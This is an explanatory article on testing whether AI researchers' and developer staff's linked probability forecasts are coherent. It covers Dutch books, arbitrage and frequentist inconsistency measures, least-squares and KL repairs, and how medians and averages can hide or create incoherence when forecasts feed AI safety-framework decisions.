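# AI researchers' probability forecasts: checking their consistency and using them in safety decisions

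## What linked forecasts are and why their consistency is checked

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how likely a person thinks an event is. Research groups collect these forecasts from people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI). They might ask for the chance that AI systems will do most of a laboratory's research by 2030, or that a model now in testing could carry out a cyberattack on its own. Some AI developers ask their own engineers similar questions and use the answers when they decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. The questions are often *linked*, meaning that logic, probability theory or a model the respondent has stated limits which answers are consistent with one another. For example, someone who thinks an event is likely by 2028 cannot sensibly think it less likely by 2030. Anyone can check for such inconsistencies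 without waiting to see what happens.

The probability in a forecast stands for a degree of belief. Nobody can observe that directly, so the classic way to measure it is through betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces the idea to Bruno de Finetti, who defined your degree of belief in an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For example, if an engineer would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 30 cents, a bet that pays one dollar if an AI agent finishes a project by December, her degree of belief in that outcome is 0.3.

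Real bets are an imperfect way to measure what people believe. People may refuse to bet, name different prices for buying and selling, or bet against their own opinion to exploit someone else. The prize can also be worthless if the bettor wins. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in the UK placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended, and a bet on an AI catastrophe would have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* add that a bet cannot elicit anyone's belief about an event that nobody can verify. Surveys ask for the probability directly, which is roughly the same as asking what price the respondent would consider fair for a bet. Surveys are cheap to run, but respondents lose no money if they answer carelessly.

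Decisions about advanced AI often have to be made before forecasts can be scored against what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that nobody has a track record on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at human level or better), because it is a one-time event that has not happened. Language models drafted this RAND review, and human researchers directed and fact-checked it. A good record on short, well-specified questions, such as whether a model will pass a given test score by next year, may not carry over to AGI. Old predictions are also little help. The review cites an analysis of 95 of them in which expert forecasts looked no different from non-expert ones, or from past predictions that had failed.

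Questions about models that already exist can be just as hard to settle. According to the same review, the broad, real-world abilities that cause most concern may be impossible to test under controlled conditions. Forecasts can also be hard to check because people react to them. If a developer responds to a warning by adding safeguards and no harm follows, the outcome does not show whether the warning was mistaken.

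Forecasts that cannot yet be scored can still be compared with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for AI systems whose judgements humans cannot verify. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, they must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whatever they know about football. If they give a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check does not show which. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a set of 3,000 such checks on questions that resolve in 2028, more than three years before the answers could be scored. Both teams tested language models, but the rules come from probability theory and apply equally to human forecasters.

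### Kinds of link

Six kinds of link cover most of what a survey about AI is likely to contain.

| Link | AI example | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | An AI agent will, or will not, complete a month-long software project unaided by the end of 2027 | They sum to 100% |
| An earlier and a later date | AI systems do most of a developer's research by the end of 2028; by the end of 2030 | The later date gets at least as much as the earlier |
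| An easier and a harder task | A model can find a flaw in a program; it can find the flaw and also exploit it | The harder task gets no more than the easier |
| A conjunction and its parts | Developer A crosses a danger threshold this year; developer B does; both do | "Both" gets no more than the smaller part, and no less than the sum of the parts minus 100% |
| A conditional and its components | A new model crosses a threshold; if it does, the developer delays release; the model crosses and the developer delays | The first times the second equals the third |
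| Exclusive outcomes | The first developer to cross is A, or B, or some other, or nobody crosses | They sum to 100% |

A respondent might put the event in the second row at 60% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2030. These answers are inconsistent, because if the event happens by 2028, it has also happened by 2030, so the later figure can't be smaller. Together they imply an impossible probability of minus 10% that the event first happens in 2029 or 2030. At least one answer must change, and until it does, someone who bets against both can guarantee a profit. Paleka and colleagues give a similarly simple example for mutually exclusive outcomes, in which a forecaster assigns 60% to a Democratic victory in a US presidential election and 60% to a Republican one.

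Forecasts for two events limit the probability that both happen to a range, but usually don't determine it exactly. Suppose a respondent gives 70% to developer A crossing the threshold and 60% to developer B. The probability that both cross must then be between 30% and 60%. It cannot exceed 60%, because both crossing requires B to cross, and it cannot fall below 30%, because the two forecasts add up to 130% and so must overlap by at least 30 percentage points. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways such constraints arise. Sometimes a few answers determine another exactly. For example, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy". In other cases the answers only limit each other to a range, because every probability must be between 0 and 1.

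Conditional forecasts require the most arithmetic from respondents. If the chance of a model crossing a threshold is 50%, and the chance of a delay given a crossing is 40%, then the chance of both must be 20%. If the chance of a delay without a crossing is 10%, the overall chance of a delay must be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%. An overall chance of 45% would be inconsistent with these conditional forecasts whatever the chance of crossing, because it is higher than both of them.

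Some links are weaker than they look. The easier-and-harder link in the table is strict because exploiting a flaw there includes finding it. The link between doing a week's work and doing a day's work is not strict, because AI abilities are uneven and a system can excel at one job while failing at a seemingly simpler one. Fluri and colleagues mostly kept to constraints that always hold, so that every violation was a real mistake, and accepted that they would miss some mistakes as a result. Links that rest on a stated model need the same care. Someone who expects the length of tasks that AI can handle to double every six months, and who expects week-long tasks by mid-2027, has committed to four-week tasks by mid-2028. If that person then gives 2031 for four-week tasks, the forecasts don't violate probability theory, but they do contradict the model, which the person has either dropped or never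 really used.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could produce them all. This formal definition, from Hess and Levine, covers every link in the table that holds by logic or probability theory. Coherence plays roughly the same role for degrees of belief as logical consistency does for ordinary beliefs, and neither guarantees accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who asks for coherence alone lacks "an analogue of truth".

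A forecaster can therefore be coherent and still badly wrong. In 2020 the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU, a new test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. A forecaster that year could have given a 1% chance that any model would reach 85% by the end of 2021, 3% by the end of 2022 and 5% by the end of 2023, with 95% for "not by the end of 2023". These forecasts are coherent because the probabilities rise with later dates and the last two sum to 100%. But GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, an outcome to which the forecaster had given only a 5% chance.

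*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published an early check of calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), which tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time when the forecasters gave a probability of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they gave less than 20%. Rain was more frequent when they gave it a higher probability, but their highest probabilities were too high, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale. A check like this needs dozens of similar questions that have been resolved, which forecasts of AGI lack.

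*Accuracy* is the closeness of forecasts to outcomes, and measuring it takes a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The best-known is the Brier score. For yes/no questions, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, one codes an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, squares the gap between forecast and outcome, and averages over all questions:

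Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The imaginary forecaster of 2020 scores (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, on "by the end of 2023", and the same on its negation. A colleague who gave 60% to "by the end of 2023" and 50% to "not by the end of 2023" would be incoherent, because the two probabilities sum to 110%, but would score better, averaging about 0.21. So neither coherence nor accuracy guarantees the other. Whether coherent people tend to be more accurate is an empirical question.

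Calibration does not guarantee accuracy either. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored a better 0.19 because they generally gave rain a higher probability on the wet occasions than on the dry ones. (Brier's original formula adds the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so his scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.) Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the missing quality sharpness, the degree to which a forecast concentrates on particular outcomes. In their view, a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

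### Why the Brier score favours honest answers

Brier worried that forecasters would report whatever improved their score instead of their true beliefs. A *proper* scoring rule removes this incentive because forecasters can expect no better score than they would get by reporting honestly. If the rule is strictly proper, any other report has a worse expected score.

Suppose an engineer believes there is a 70% chance that a model will pass some test, and reports a probability *q*. With probability 0.7 the model passes and the penalty is (1 − *q*)². With probability 0.3 it fails and the penalty is *q*². The expected penalty is

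0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*².

Reporting 70% gives 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25. For an actual belief *p* and a reported probability *q*, the expression simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the engineer can't change it. The second term is zero, its minimum, when *q* equals *p*.

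Not every sensible-looking formula rewards honest forecasts. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, an honest forecast of 70% would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so the engineer would do best to feign certainty. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, sets the penalty at the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalises confident mistakes extremely heavily. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

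All of this assumes that someone will eventually score the forecasts and that the respondent cares about the result. An employee who answers a survey about 2030 may have left the job long before then, and other considerations can easily outweigh a score they might never receive.

### Who answers, and what depends on the answers

Those other considerations vary by respondent. The large surveys of the field go to academic AI researchers, who know the methods and published results but do not normally see unreleased models. Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field.

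Technical staff at developers, the researchers and engineers who build and test the systems, see more than outsiders do. The companies own the most informative data on how much AI already contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes. According to the same review, researchers at these companies have incentives to emphasise AI's growing contribution. In a safety decision, they could instead have an incentive to give low probabilities, since a high one might delay a product they have spent a year on.

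Evaluation bodies such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute also employ technical staff. Their view is worth having because they have no product to launch, but they usually depend on a developer for access to a model before its release.

Few people in any of these groups are practised forecasters. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh knowledge of AI against skill at forecasting. Even people with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

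Their answers matter most when a developer has to apply its *safety framework*, a published policy that ties safeguards to what the company's models can do. Most of these policies centre on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a fuller risk assessment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three detailed frameworks that existed at the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They covered threats such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Each company committed to assessing whether its models were approaching a threshold and, if so, to taking measures including tighter security for the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to copy it. By March 2025 the list in METR (2025) had grown to twelve policies.

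These thresholds concern specific dangerous abilities that may well arrive before AGI, so the relevant forecasts are narrower than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The thresholds also leave a lot to judgement. One edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine policies and notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Where test scores can't determine whether a model has reached a threshold, somebody has to judge, and some developers have asked their own staff.

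Anyone who receives those staff probabilities has to work out whether they are consistent with one another, and whether they come from evidence that outsiders lack or from a shortcut such as rounding or copying a public forecast. The recipient must then work out what can be decided, given both answers.

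## How incoherence is measured and repaired

The betting definition of probability leads to a test of coherence. Suppose a forecaster must buy or sell bets at the prices their probabilities imply, and someone else chooses the bets. De Finetti proved that the probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets at those prices guarantees the forecaster a loss. Philosophers call a set that does guarantee a loss a Dutch book.

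The easier half of this theorem is that coherent probabilities never allow a Dutch book. If all the prices come from a single probability distribution, every bet has an expected value of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so none can exist. The harder half is that incoherent probabilities always allow a Dutch book.

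### A guaranteed profit from four answers

Suppose an engineer answers four questions about her company's next model. She gives a 40% chance that it crosses a capability threshold (call this A). If it does, she sees a 60% chance that the company delays the release (B), and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. In reply to a separate question, she puts the overall chance of a delay at 50%. But her other answers already determine that figure:

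P(B) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

A bettor can turn the gap between 0.50 and 0.30 into a certain profit. The bettor sells the engineer a bet on B for 50 cents and must pay a dollar if the company delays. The bettor also buys two conditional bets. The first costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the model crosses and the company delays, but the bettor gets the 60 cents back if the model doesn't cross. The second costs 10 cents and pays a dollar if the model doesn't cross and the company delays, with a refund if the model crosses. Finally, the bettor buys a half-size bet on A, which costs 20 cents and pays 50 cents if the model crosses.

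| What happens | Sell B at 0.50 | Buy "B if A" at 0.60 | Buy "B if not A" at 0.10 | Buy half of A at 0.40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.50 | +0.40 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| A, no B | +0.50 | −0.60 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| B, no A | −0.50 | 0 | +0.90 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Neither | +0.50 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.20 |

The half unit of A evens out the result. Without it, the bettor would lose 10 cents if the model crossed and gain 40 cents if it didn't. With it, the bettor earns 20 cents either way, which is the gap between the engineer's 0.50 and the 0.30 that her other answers imply. If she had said 0.20 instead, the bettor would have reversed every trade and earned 10 cents.

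The profit doesn't show which answer is mistaken. The engineer could restore coherence in ways that reflect very different opinions about the model. She could lower the chance of a delay to 30%, or keep it at 50% and raise the chance of a crossing to 80%, since 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50.

### A test for any set of answers

A survey might ask each person thirty linked questions, which are harder to check by hand than four. The general test starts with a list of *possible worlds*, each a complete account of which events happen. The engineer's questions have four possible worlds, one for each row of the table. Her answers are coherent if these worlds can be given non-negative weights that add up to 1 and reproduce every answer. The probability of an event is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens.

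Let w₁ to w₄ be the weights of the four worlds, in the order of the table. The engineer's answers require that

- w₁ + w₂ = 0.4 (the model crosses)
- w₁ = 0.6 × (w₁ + w₂) (a delay if it crosses)
- w₃ = 0.1 × (w₃ + w₄) (a delay if it doesn't)
- w₁ + w₃ = 0.5 (a delay overall)
- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ = 1

The conditions on a crossing make w₁ equal to 0.24. The weights w₃ and w₄ must then add up to 0.6, so w₃ must be 0.06. This makes w₁ + w₃ equal to 0.30 instead of the required 0.5, so no weights fit.

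All these conditions are linear, because they only add weights or multiply them by fixed numbers. A search for numbers that satisfy linear conditions is a *linear program*, and standard software can quickly solve one with thousands of worlds. Hess and Levine prove the harder half of de Finetti's theorem using Farkas' lemma, a 1902 result about linear inequalities. The lemma implies that either suitable weights or a Dutch book exists, but never both. So when the software finds no weights, it can produce the bets that make up a Dutch book, and the analyst can see from these which answers conflict.

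Coherence can also be shown geometrically, with each possible world as a point. Suppose a respondent gives the probabilities that developer A crosses a threshold, that developer B does, and that both do. If 1 stands for "yes" and 0 for "no", the possible worlds are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Hess and Levine, using an example about warm and rainy weather, show that coherent answers fill the tetrahedron with these four points as its corners, so incoherent answers lie outside it. Each face of the tetrahedron corresponds to a rule that coherent answers must obey, such as that the probability of both developers crossing the threshold can't exceed the probability of A crossing it.

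The same linear program can find the range of coherent answers to a further question. Suppose the survey had never asked the engineer about a delay without a crossing. Her 40% and 60% would then have been consistent with any overall chance of a delay from 24% to 84%, including her answer of 50%. A respondent may therefore pass a short survey only because it asked too few linked questions to reveal a conflict.

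The list of worlds can become very long. Ten unrelated yes/no events have 1,024 possible worlds, and thirty have more than a billion. Logical links between events shorten the list. Five deadlines for the same event have only six possible worlds, because the event happens by the first deadline, happens in one of the four gaps between deadlines, or has not happened by the last. Checking forecasts for several deadlines for one event therefore takes much less computation than checking forecasts for many separate events.

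### Two measures that allow for noise

A pass-or-fail consistency test is too strict for real forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that an election model might give a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next, which is no reason to discard it. They therefore define two measures that increase smoothly as the answers become more inconsistent.

The *arbitrage measure* is based on the profit a bettor could guarantee. At fixed prices this profit has no limit, because the bettor can keep raising the stakes however small the inconsistency is. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine that the forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices of a market maker who moves the price with every trade, so that each further trade on the same side earns less. If the forecaster's probability for an event is *f* and the bettor moves the price to *p*, the bettor earns

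log(*p* / *f*) if the event happens, and log((1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*)) if it doesn't.

One of these amounts is a loss. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee across all the linked questions. It is zero when the answers are coherent. The prices that achieve this maximum are coherent, so they also serve as a repaired set of answers.

For an event at probability *f* and its negation at *g*, the measure has a simple formula:

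−2 × log( √(*f*(1 − *g*)) + √((1 − *f*)*g*) )

When two answers should total 100%, answers of 50% and 51% score about 0.0001, and answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation. Inconsistencies near 0% or 100% score higher than equally large ones in the middle. For example, 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057. This suits safety questions, where the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance of disaster matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

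Conditional forecasts also have a formula. If *f* is the probability of the first event, *g* the probability of the second given the first, and *h* the probability of both, the measure is

−2 × log( √(*fgh*) + √((1 − *fg*)(1 − *h*)) )

Answers of 50%, 40% and 30%, where the last should be 20%, score about 0.013, just over the limit. There is no such simple formula for the score of the engineer's four answers, but calculating it numerically gives about 0.043, roughly four times the limit. The coherent probabilities in her case are about 45% for a crossing, 70% for a delay if there is a crossing, 15% for a delay if there isn't, and 40% for a delay overall.

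The *frequentist measure* compares an inconsistency with the amount of noise one might expect. Imagine a forecaster who simulates the future *n* times and reports how often each event occurs. Even if the simulation is perfect, the reported probabilities will vary by chance, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for an event of true probability *p*. The frequentist measure divides the gap between the answers by the size of this chance variation:

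measure = gap / √(noise + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when all answers are 0% or 100%. The cut-off, rather than the noise term, includes *n*. The gap and the noise for four of the paper's ten checks are as follows.

| Check | Answers | Gap | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *a* for an event, *b* for its negation | Between *a* + *b* and 1 | *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) |
| Conjunction, upper limit | *a* and *b* for two events, *c* for both; *m* is the smaller of *a* and *b* | How far *c* is above *m* | *c*(1 − *c*) + *m*(1 − *m*) |
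| Conjunction, lower limit | As above | How far *c* is below *a* + *b* − 1 | *a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*) + *c*(1 − *c*) |
| Conditional | *a* for an event, *b* for a second event given the first, *c* for both | Between *ab* and *c* | *a*²*b*(1 − *b*) + *b*²*a*(1 − *a*) + *c*(1 − *c*) |
| Expected evidence | *a* for one event, *b* for another if it happens, *c* for the other if it doesn't, *d* for the other overall | Between *ab* + (1 − *a*)*c* and *d* | *d*(1 − *d*) + *a*²*b*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)²*c*(1 − *c*) + (*b* − *c*)²*a*(1 − *a*) |

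The engineer failed the check for expected evidence, which compares an overall forecast with the weighted average of the conditional ones. Her gap is 0.20 and her noise term is about 0.38, so she scores about 0.32.

Paleka and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.129. They assume 400 simulated futures, which gives a 50% forecast a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and they allow a gap of up to 2.58 standard deviations, which covers 99% of chance variation in a two-sided test. They chose these values so that roughly the same answers would fail under both measures. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 59% for its negation score 0.128 and just pass, while 50% and 60% fail.

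These cut-offs were designed for language models, and human respondents may need looser ones. Someone who believes an event has a 45% chance and its negation 55% might round both up to the nearest ten, answer 50% and 60%, and fail the check even though their beliefs are coherent.

No single check is enough, because careless answers can satisfy some of them. A respondent who says 50% to everything passes the checks for negation, expected evidence, and giving the same answer when a question is reworded. But they fail the conditional check, because their answers imply a 25% chance of both events happening (half of 50%), and they gave 50%. Their arbitrage measure on that check is about 0.07, seven times the limit.

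### Finding the nearest coherent answers

The simplest way to deal with a conflict is to show it to the respondent and ask which answer to change. When this isn't possible, an analyst can use *coherent adjustment*, which replaces the answers with the nearest coherent set. Osherson and Vardi's version, the coherent approximation principle, chooses the coherent probabilities that minimize the sum of the squared changes from the originals.

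Suppose someone is asked which developer will be the first to cross a threshold. They give 50% to developer A, 40% to developer B, and 30% to "some other developer, or nobody". These outcomes are exclusive and cover every possibility, but their probabilities add up to 120%. The least-squares repair takes the extra 20 points away in equal parts:

| Outcome | Original | Change | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
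| Developer A | 0.500 | −0.067 | 0.433 |
| Developer B | 0.400 | −0.067 | 0.333 |
| Other or nobody | 0.300 | −0.067 | 0.233 |

The repaired answers score better whatever happens. Total squared error falls from 0.50 to about 0.487 if A is first, from 0.70 to about 0.687 if B is first, and from 0.90 to about 0.887 otherwise. Hess and Levine set out the general theorem, which Predd and others proved in 2009. Every proper scoring rule has a matching distance measure, and the coherent set nearest to the original incoherent set by that measure scores better than the original whatever happens. For the Brier score, the matching measure is squared distance, as used in least squares.

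This guarantee applies only to the total, so a repair may not improve the one forecast a developer cares about. If A is first, the squared error on A rises from 0.25 to 0.32, and the improvement comes entirely from the other two answers. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy when they used linked questions to adjust a language model's forecasts.

Osherson and Vardi designed their method for panels of experts. An analyst can put everyone's answers into one set and find the nearest coherent probabilities for all of them, even if the experts contradict themselves or answer different questions. However, the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Osherson and Vardi's program took several hours on a panel of moderate size.

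Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, made the method much faster by enforcing coherence within small groups of questions. One group might contain an event and its negation, and another a conjunction and its two parts. The program repairs each group in turn and repeats the cycle until the probabilities settle. Repairing one group can disturb another, but each complete cycle leaves the total squared error the same or lower, whichever events occur. The final probabilities are coherent within every group but may still be incoherent when several groups are combined.

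The program was tested on five collections of forecasts, in which each person had judged 10 simple events and 24 combinations of events. The largest came from 47 business students forecasting stock performance. It contained 1,598 different events built from 30 basic ones, so a complete list of possible worlds would have had up to about a billion entries. The program took about ten seconds on a computer of the time, and it settled within ten cycles on all five collections. Surveys of AI researchers or technical staff ask far fewer linked questions, so computing power is unlikely to limit efforts to check them.

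### Other ways to measure distance

Least squares can behave badly when the answers are far from coherent. Hess and Levine discuss an alternative based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much extra surprise a person should expect if they forecast *q* when the true probability is *p*:

*p* × log(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

Adding this up over all the answers gives the distance that matches the logarithmic score. When outcomes are exclusive and exhaustive, the repair multiplies the odds of every outcome by the same factor. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, studies a related distance, the generalised KL divergence. Its repair for such outcomes divides each probability by the sum of all the probabilities.

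The choice makes little difference in the example about developers, but it matters a lot in a more extreme example from Hess and Levine, in which someone gives three mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 10%, 60% and 99%.

| Original answers | Least squares | Divide by the total | Hess and Levine's KL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 30% | 43%, 33%, 23% | 42%, 33%, 25% | 43%, 33%, 24% |
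| 10%, 60%, 99% | 0%, 30%, 70% | 6%, 36%, 59% | 1%, 11%, 89% |

Taking equal amounts from 10%, 60% and 99% would push the 10% below zero, so least squares sets it to zero and splits the rest of the excess between the other two. This treats an outcome the respondent thought possible as impossible. Under the KL version, the 99% answer pulls the 60% down to 11%, because the method treats a near-certain answer as strong evidence. That is reasonable if the respondent was almost certain, but harmful if they typed 99% carelessly. When the repaired figures depend this much on the method, the analyst would do better to go back to the respondent.

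### Repairing before or after averaging

Survey reports usually give one figure for the whole group. To get it, an analyst can repair each person's answers and then average them, or average first and repair the result. Pettigrew asks when the order matters. He imagines two influenza experts, Amira and Benito, judging whether the next pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives 50% to "yes" and 10% to "no", and Benito gives 20% and 60%.

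With least squares, the order of repairing and averaging makes no difference here. Repairing first changes Amira's answers to 70% and 30% and Benito's to 30% and 70%, so their average is 50% for "yes". Averaging first gives 35% for both answers, which least squares then repairs to 50%.

If the analyst divides by the total instead, Amira's "yes" becomes 83% and Benito's 25%, with an average of 54%. Averaging first still gives 35% for "yes" and 35% for "no", and dividing by the total then makes each 50%. The final figure now depends on whether the analyst averages or divides first, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell which order was used.

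Dividing by the total gives the same result before or after a geometric average, which multiplies the two experts' probabilities for each answer, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Both orders give 56% for "yes". Pettigrew proves that these pairings are unique within a large family of distances, the additive Bregman divergences. Only least squares always gives the same result before and after ordinary averaging, and only the generalised KL divergence does so for geometric averaging, provided the analyst measures distance from the coherent set to the original answers. His proofs mainly concern exclusive and exhaustive outcomes, and the agreement for least squares can fail when a repair would push an answer below zero.

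Someone who already has a reason to prefer a particular average or distance can use Pettigrew's results to choose the other to match. As he notes, the results don't show which average or distance is right. Most surveys that report averages use the arithmetic mean, so least squares is the natural repair for them.

Pooling answers can also treat respondents unfairly. Hess and Levine give the example of a meteorologist who forecasts a 40% chance of rain and a 70% chance of clouds. Her forecast already implies a 30% chance of clear sky, so stating it would add no information. But a method that adds up the distance over every stated answer would give her more influence for stating it. Hess and Levine suggest working out all the probabilities that follow from each person's answers and averaging the distance over that set, so that everyone counts equally. In a staff survey, this would prevent someone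 who filled in every optional question from dominating the result.

### Averages and medians can hide or create incoherence

Many surveys report the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order, because a few extreme respondents can't move it far. But the medians of a group can be incoherent even when every member is coherent. Suppose three people forecast which of three developers will be the first to cross a threshold:

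| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Second person | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Third person | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each person is confident and coherent, but they disagree with each other. The medians add up to only 30%, and someone who saw only the medians might conclude that the respondents didn't understand probability. The averages are one third each and add up to 100%.

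Medians preserve some kinds of consistency. If everyone thinks an event is at least as likely to happen by a later date as by an earlier one, the medians will show the same order. If everyone's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 100%, the medians will too. But medians can be incoherent for three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, as in the table, and for conjunctions. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two events and 80% to both happening, a second gives 90%, 10% and 0%, and a third gives 10%, 90% and 0%. Each person is coherent, but the medians are 90%, 90% and 0%, which is incoherent because two events with a 90% chance each must have at least an 80% chance of happening together.

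Ordinary averages are safer. They remain coherent if everyone is coherent and answers the same questions about whether events will happen, but Predd and colleagues show that they can fail when people skip questions. In their example, Alice gives 75% to one event and 20% to another. Bob gives 60% to the first event and 40% to both happening, and Chris gives 0% to the second event and 0% to both. Each person's forecasts are coherent, but the averages are 10% for the second event and 20% for both, and two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

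Conditional questions can also make averages incoherent. Suppose one engineer gives a 90% chance of a crossing and a 90% chance of a delay if there is a crossing, which implies an 81% chance of both. A colleague gives 10% and 10%, which implies 1%. The averages are 50%, 50% and 41%, but the first two imply a 25% chance of both. An analyst can avoid this by averaging only the probabilities of a crossing and of both events, then dividing the second average by the first to get a conditional probability of 82%.

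Group figures can also hide individual mistakes. If one person gives 70% to an event and 50% to its negation, and another gives 30% and 50%, both are incoherent, but their averages are a coherent 50% and 50%. A group summary, coherent or not, therefore can't show whether anyone made a mistake. The check has to use each person's answers, so outsiders can't do it if an organisation publishes only medians.

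### Limits of checks and repairs

Every check assumes that the linked questions use the same definitions. If one question asks whether a model *crosses* a threshold and another asks whether the developer *announces* that it has, different answers may reflect a real difference between the events. Paleka and colleagues give an example of inconsistent wording within a single forecasting question. Its title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its detailed rules count any landing up to 31 December 2030, so someone who reads only the title would forecast for a period one year shorter. The team used a language model to reject sets of their own linked questions that lacked the intended logical relationship. Survey designers need a similar check before blaming respondents for conflicting answers, especially as [researchers' answers can shift with the framing of a question](#).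 The answers must also come from the same time, since an engineer who sees new test results between two surveys has good reason to change her forecast.

Forecasts can still be poor after a repair makes them coherent. In the data that Predd and colleagues used, Houston homeowners who forecast local house prices and pollution had an average Brier score of 0.318. Repairing each person's answers improved the average to 0.257, but they would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. The business students' average improved from 0.309 to 0.273, which was also worse than 0.25.

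A repair can also change correct answers to fit a mistaken one. Suppose the engineer meant to type 30% for the overall chance of a delay but accidentally typed 50%, and her other answers were exactly what she believed. The repair that comes with the arbitrage measure would lower the 50% to 40%, but it would also raise her 40%, 60% and 10% to about 45%, 70% and 15%, leaving all four figures different from what she believes.

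The opposite case may be more serious for a safety decision. The engineer's 50% may have been her best-informed answer, because she had heard that managers were already planning a delay, and she may have answered the other questions without much thought. The repair would then dilute the one answer that contained private information. An analyst can reduce this risk by giving some answers more weight, and Hess and Levine show how to do so when each estimate comes from a known number of observations. Staff forecasts rarely come with such a number, so the analyst would have to ask what each answer is based on. Keeping the original answers next to the repaired ones would also let the decision-maker see which figures moved and by how much.

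## Experiments on whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Psychologists began comparing people's coherence with their accuracy in the 1980s, and the early studies found no consistent correlation. *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, argues that those experiments were unlikely to find one because they had too few participants and their coherence scores let opposite errors cancel out. Someone whose probabilities for an event and its negation added up to 120% on one question and 80% on the next would have looked perfectly coherent. More recent studies found a link. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, for example, the most accurate 2% of forecasters also did better than the rest on tests of logical coherence.

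For forecasts about AI, the reason consistency is linked to accuracy matters more than the strength of the link. A coherent forecast about 2030 deserves extra trust if the forecaster is coherent because they know the subject, but it may not if they are coherent because they are careful with arithmetic.

### Why people give incoherent answers

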